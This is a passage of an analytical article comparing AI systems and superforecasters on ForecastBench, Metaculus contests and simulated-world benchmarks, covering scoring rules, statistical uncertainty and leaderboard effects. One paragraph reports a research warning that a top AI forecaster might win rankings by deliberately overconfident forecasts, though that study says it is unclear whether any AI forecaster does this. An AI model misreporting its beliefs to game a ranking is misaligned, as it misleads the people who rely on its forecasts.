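An index of 70.6 is the score of someone who gives 70.6% to everything that happens and 29.4% to everything that does not. It is not the percentage of forecasts that were right, because someone who gave 51% and 49% instead would be on the right side every time and have an index of only 51.

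The square root also makes the same reduction in Brier score raise the index more when the score is already low. Lowering a Brier score from 0.25 to 0.24 raises the index by 1.0 point, while lowering it from 0.05 to 0.04 raises it by 2.4. For the same forecasts, extending a straight line through past AI scores gave parity with superforecasters in March 2027 using the Brier score and May 2027 using the index.

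Kučinskas and colleagues first wrote that the index was strictly proper because it always ranks forecasters in the same order as the Brier score. They withdrew the claim in an addendum of 5 March 2026, after two readers pointed out the mistake. On a single question with forecast f and outcome o, the square root of (f − o)² is |f − o|, so the index is 100 × (1 − |f − o|). The index therefore rises as absolute error falls, which rewards forecasters for rounding their probabilities to 0 or 1.

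With more questions, the forecaster wants the highest expected value of the index, which depends on the average of √B, where B is the Brier score over all the questions. The average of a square root is not the square root of the average, so the best forecast can differ from the honest one. But as the number of independent questions grows, B varies less, and the two goals converge. In the addendum's example, every event has a true probability of 70%. Working through the formula gives these best forecasts:

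| Independent questions | Forecast that maximizes the expected index |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 10 | about 72% |
| 30 | about 71% |

ForecastBench evaluates each model on hundreds of questions, so the incentive to exaggerate is small, though questions that depend on the same event provide less independent evidence than the same number of unrelated questions. The mistake also did not affect the ranking, because the institute averages the squared errors before taking the square root. Taking the square root of each squared error and then averaging would have ranked the forecasters by MAE.

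### The parity finding of July 2026

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models. A test of the hypothesis that it was exactly as accurate as the superforecasters gave a one-sided p-value of 0.41. The p-values were 0.16 and 0.15 for two entries from xAI and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind.

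Cassi's system was also the first named AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. The institute considers these questions a better test of judgment because many concern one-off events with no data series to look up. Seventeen entries ranked above the superforecasters on the other half of the questions in preliminary results.

The institute cautioned that superforecasters last made forecasts for the benchmark in 2024, and that the statistical extrapolation linking them to current systems becomes less reliable with time. It also noted that results may shift as more questions resolve, and that many confidence intervals overlap substantially, which is more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

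A high p-value does not establish equality, since an imprecise comparison would produce one too. The figures that Dominus calculated for market questions in August show how imprecise this comparison is:

| Forecast | Squared error minus the market's | 95% interval | Brier Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cassi | −0.0220 | −0.0403 to −0.0055 | 76.6 |
| Superforecasters' median | −0.0173 | −0.0354 to −0.0016 | 75.6 |
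| Market price on the due date | 0 | | 72.3 |
| Market price ten days earlier | 0.0076 | | 70.9 |

Cassi leads the superforecasters by 0.0047. The two answered different questions, so their errors do not cancel, and the standard error of the gap is about 0.012. The 95% interval runs from a superforecaster lead of about 0.02 to a Cassi lead of about 0.03. Either lead would be large compared with the market's Brier score of 0.077. Only 57 of the superforecasters' market questions have resolved, and testing more AI systems will not increase that number.

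### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment, a company that sells forecasts by superforecasters, disputes the finding. It had already criticized the benchmark in April, arguing in *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* that the superforecasters and the AI systems had answered different questions. Developers have also known the form and data sources of the generated questions for some time, whereas the superforecasters first saw them in 2024.

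After the July announcement, Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* compared the contest to a race that the superforecasters had left two years earlier. The people in the 2024 round worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. Superforecasters normally discuss questions in teams and revise their answers, and research has found that both practices improve accuracy. The company also doubts that all market questions, such as whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo, require special judgment.

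Good Judgment's objection to the frozen sample needs some qualification. Forecasts on resolved questions do not become less accurate with time, and the adjustment is meant to account for the change of questions. But the sample cannot show how well superforecasters would do today, working in teams and perhaps with AI assistance. The July result describes one group's forecasts under particular conditions, and Good Judgment is right that better conditions were available.

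The company also suspects that AI systems copy the market. ForecastBench gives forecasters each market's price from ten days before the due date, and the forecasts of one older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with these prices. Dominus found that the institute's own baseline models had a median Brier Index of 68.1 on market questions when they saw the price and 51.5 when they did not. They would have scored higher, at 70.9, if they had submitted the price unchanged.

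However, copying market prices cannot explain Cassi's score of 76.6. Repeating the price it was shown would have scored 70.9, and finding and repeating the newest price would have scored 72.3. The superforecasters also saw the market prices, and some cited them in their reasoning.

### The best of several hundred entries

Another difficulty is that AI developers have submitted hundreds of entries and the headlines are about the top few. Suppose ten systems are equally good and each score has a standard error of 0.009, about the same as Cassi's. If their luck is independent, the luckiest will on average appear about 0.014 better than it is. Systems that answer the same questions share some of their luck, which reduces this effect, but the effect could still easily exceed Cassi's 0.0047 lead over the superforecasters.

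Good Judgment reports that four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on the preliminary leaderboard in March 2026, but only one still did by April.

Dominus tested 527 entries against the market. After a correction for the number of tests, 442 were significantly worse and none was significantly better. The comparison uses the market price on the due date, which is newer and slightly more accurate than the one forecasters saw, so a forecaster could match the earlier price and still do worse than the market. Without the correction, Cassi (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters (p = 0.017) were both significantly better than the market. Dominus defends not correcting these two results because other people had singled out both entries beforehand. That is reasonable for the superforecasters, but the institute singled out Cassi because it had ranked first, largely on the same questions.

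Competition for first place can also reward dishonest forecasts, even under a proper score. Suppose the same election settles every question in a set, and either party is equally likely to win. An honest forecaster says 50% each time and scores 0.25. A forecaster who treats one party's victory as certain has a worse expected score, 0.50, but gets a perfect score half the time. Paleka and colleagues warn that the top entry on a leaderboard may rank first because of this kind of overconfidence, though they say it is unclear whether current AI forecasters behave this way. They recommend testing forecasters over several separate periods, so that no single event decides the ranking.

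### Why the published index drifts

On market questions, the superforecasters had a Brier Index of 80.3 in April 2026 and 75.6 in August, although they had made no new forecasts. Dominus traced the fall to the mean difficulty that the institute adds back. It rose by 37% in four months as more questions resolved:

| | 9 April | 10 August |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difficulty of market questions | 0.056 | 0.077 |
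| Superforecasters' loss relative to the market | −0.0173 | −0.0173 |
| Superforecasters' Brier Index | 80.3 | 75.6 |
| Market price's Brier Index | 76.3 | 72.3 |
| Gap between the two indexes | 4.0 | 3.3 |

For August, the calculation is −0.0173 + 0.0769 = 0.0596, and the square root of that, 0.244, gives an index of 75.6. Every score on a given day uses the same constant, so each day's ranking remains valid. But comparing Cassi's 76.6 in August with the superforecasters' 80.3 in April would suggest a human lead that does not appear on the August leaderboard. The gap between two unchanged sets of forecasts also shrinks, because the square-root curve is flatter at higher losses.

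Dominus therefore recommends quoting the loss relative to the market, which does not drift, and showing on the leaderboard the score an entrant would get by copying the market price. The institute told Dominus that it uses the due-date price as the reference because entrants on the main leaderboard have tools and could look it up. Dominus acknowledges that the institute had disclosed the adjustment and the advantage of seeing prices, and objects mainly to how other people quote the index.

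The institute announced a new superforecaster round for the fall of 2026, but no results had appeared by early December. If AI systems answer the same questions at the same time, the comparison will no longer depend on the difficulty adjustment. Good Judgment expects little improvement if the new round has the same format as the last.

### Metaculus's contests on shared questions

Pairing forecasts by question makes a visible difference even between AI systems. In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, Kevin Murphy (2026) found that question difficulty accounted for 62% of the variance in performance on past ForecastBench questions. His own system had an index of 73.3 over two sets of questions, while xAI's Grok 4.20 had 70.5 over only one of them. On the questions both systems answered, the gap shrank from 2.8 points to 1.4, which chance could easily explain (p = 0.51).

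The forecasting website Metaculus compares people and AI systems, or "bots", in this way, and its *FutureEval Spring Results* describes the procedure for early 2026. Ten professional forecasters with strong records on the site answered 99 questions that the bots also answered. Metaculus chose the ten best bots by their scores on other questions, which avoids rewarding them for luck on the 99. It then took each team's median forecast for yes-or-no questions. The bots could not see the professionals' forecasts. The professionals could discuss their forecasts with each other, which addresses one of Good Judgment's complaints about ForecastBench.

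If the bot team gave probability b to what happened and the professionals gave it probability h, the bots' head-to-head score is

100 × ln(b/h).

This is 100 times the difference between the teams' log scores on that question. Subtracting the logarithm of h leaves the score strictly proper because h does not depend on the bots' forecast.

With more than two participants, Metaculus uses a "peer score", which is a forecaster's average head-to-head score against everyone else. Suppose three people gave 80%, 60% and 40% to an event that happened. The first gets 100 ln(80/60) = 28.8 against the second and 100 ln(80/40) = 69.3 against the third, for a peer score of 49.0. The others get 5.9 and −54.9. Peer scores on a question always add up to zero, so a hard question does not lower everyone's score. But a mediocre forecaster can have a high peer score against weak forecasters.

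The bot team's average head-to-head scores have been:

| Season | Bots against professionals | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.5 to 6.0 |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a two-sided p-value of 0.935 for the latest figure, and the last interval is approximated from that p-value. A score of −20 means that the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did. A score of −0.26 means they typically gave it about a quarter of one percent less.

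The professionals' lead in summer 2026 is therefore no evidence that they were better, but a real lead of several points for either side would also fit the data. Individual comparisons still favored people, with four of the ten professionals beating every bot. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, far below the team of the best ten.

The two teams answered the same questions within each season, but the questions changed between seasons. If the 2026 questions were easier for everyone, the teams' forecasts would have been closer together, and the gap would have shrunk without any improvement by the bots. The much narrower interval for spring 2026 suggests that the teams did differ less from question to question. But a gap of zero means equal accuracy in every season, and three of the four earlier intervals exclude zero while both recent ones include it.

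The Metaculus and ForecastBench results agree, although they involve different people, questions and loss measures. Together, they are better evidence that AI and human forecasters perform about equally well than either result alone. Neither contest tests long-range forecasts or forecasts made by people and AI systems working together.

### Simulated worlds with known probabilities

In every contest so far, a forecast of 70% might have been right whether or not the event happened. Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *ForecastBench-Sim* by asking about simulated worlds. They run a simulation up to some point, describe its state to a language model, and ask about the simulation's future. Then they replay the simulation 1,000 times from that point with different random numbers. The share of replays in which an event happens is its true probability q, apart from a small sampling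 error.

For a forecast f, they can therefore calculate the excess Brier score directly:

(f − q)².

With real events this is impossible, because q is unknown.

For events with a probability of 5% or less, they use the excess log score in bits. If q is 2%, forecasts of 4% and 0.02% both have an excess Brier score of about 0.0004. The excess log score is 0.009 bits for the forecast of 4%, which is twice q, and 0.105 bits for the forecast of 0.02%, which is a hundredth of q.

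Lee and colleagues tested 24 language models, mostly with little or no extended reasoning. In a city simulator based on SimCity, 17 of them beat a base rate calculated from other cities on questions with probabilities between 5% and 95%. On rare events, such as some disasters, every model's mean forecast was too high, ranging from 5% to 30%, while the events had a mean probability of 1.5%.

The models did much worse in FreeCiv, a strategy game in which computer-controlled civilizations compete. Their average excess Brier score was 0.141, and the best model scored 0.103. Forecasting the base rate from other games scored 0.074, and always forecasting 50% would have done about as well. The researchers had spread the true probabilities evenly between 5% and 95%, which favors always forecasting 50%, but the models' forecasts also had a correlation of only 0.19 with the true probabilities.

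More capable models generally did better across the benchmark, with a correlation of 0.86 between overall scores and a general index of AI capability. But no people took part, so these results cannot settle the dispute about superforecasters. Skill at predicting a game also may not carry over to elections or wars.

Even when q is known, scores on different questions are not comparable. Excess loss removes the effect of unpredictable outcomes, but some probabilities are still harder to work out than others. Someone who always says 50% has almost no excess loss if every event has a true probability close to 50%. The same person has an excess loss of about 0.07 if the true probabilities are spread evenly from 5% to 95%, and about 0.20 if they are all 5% or 95%.
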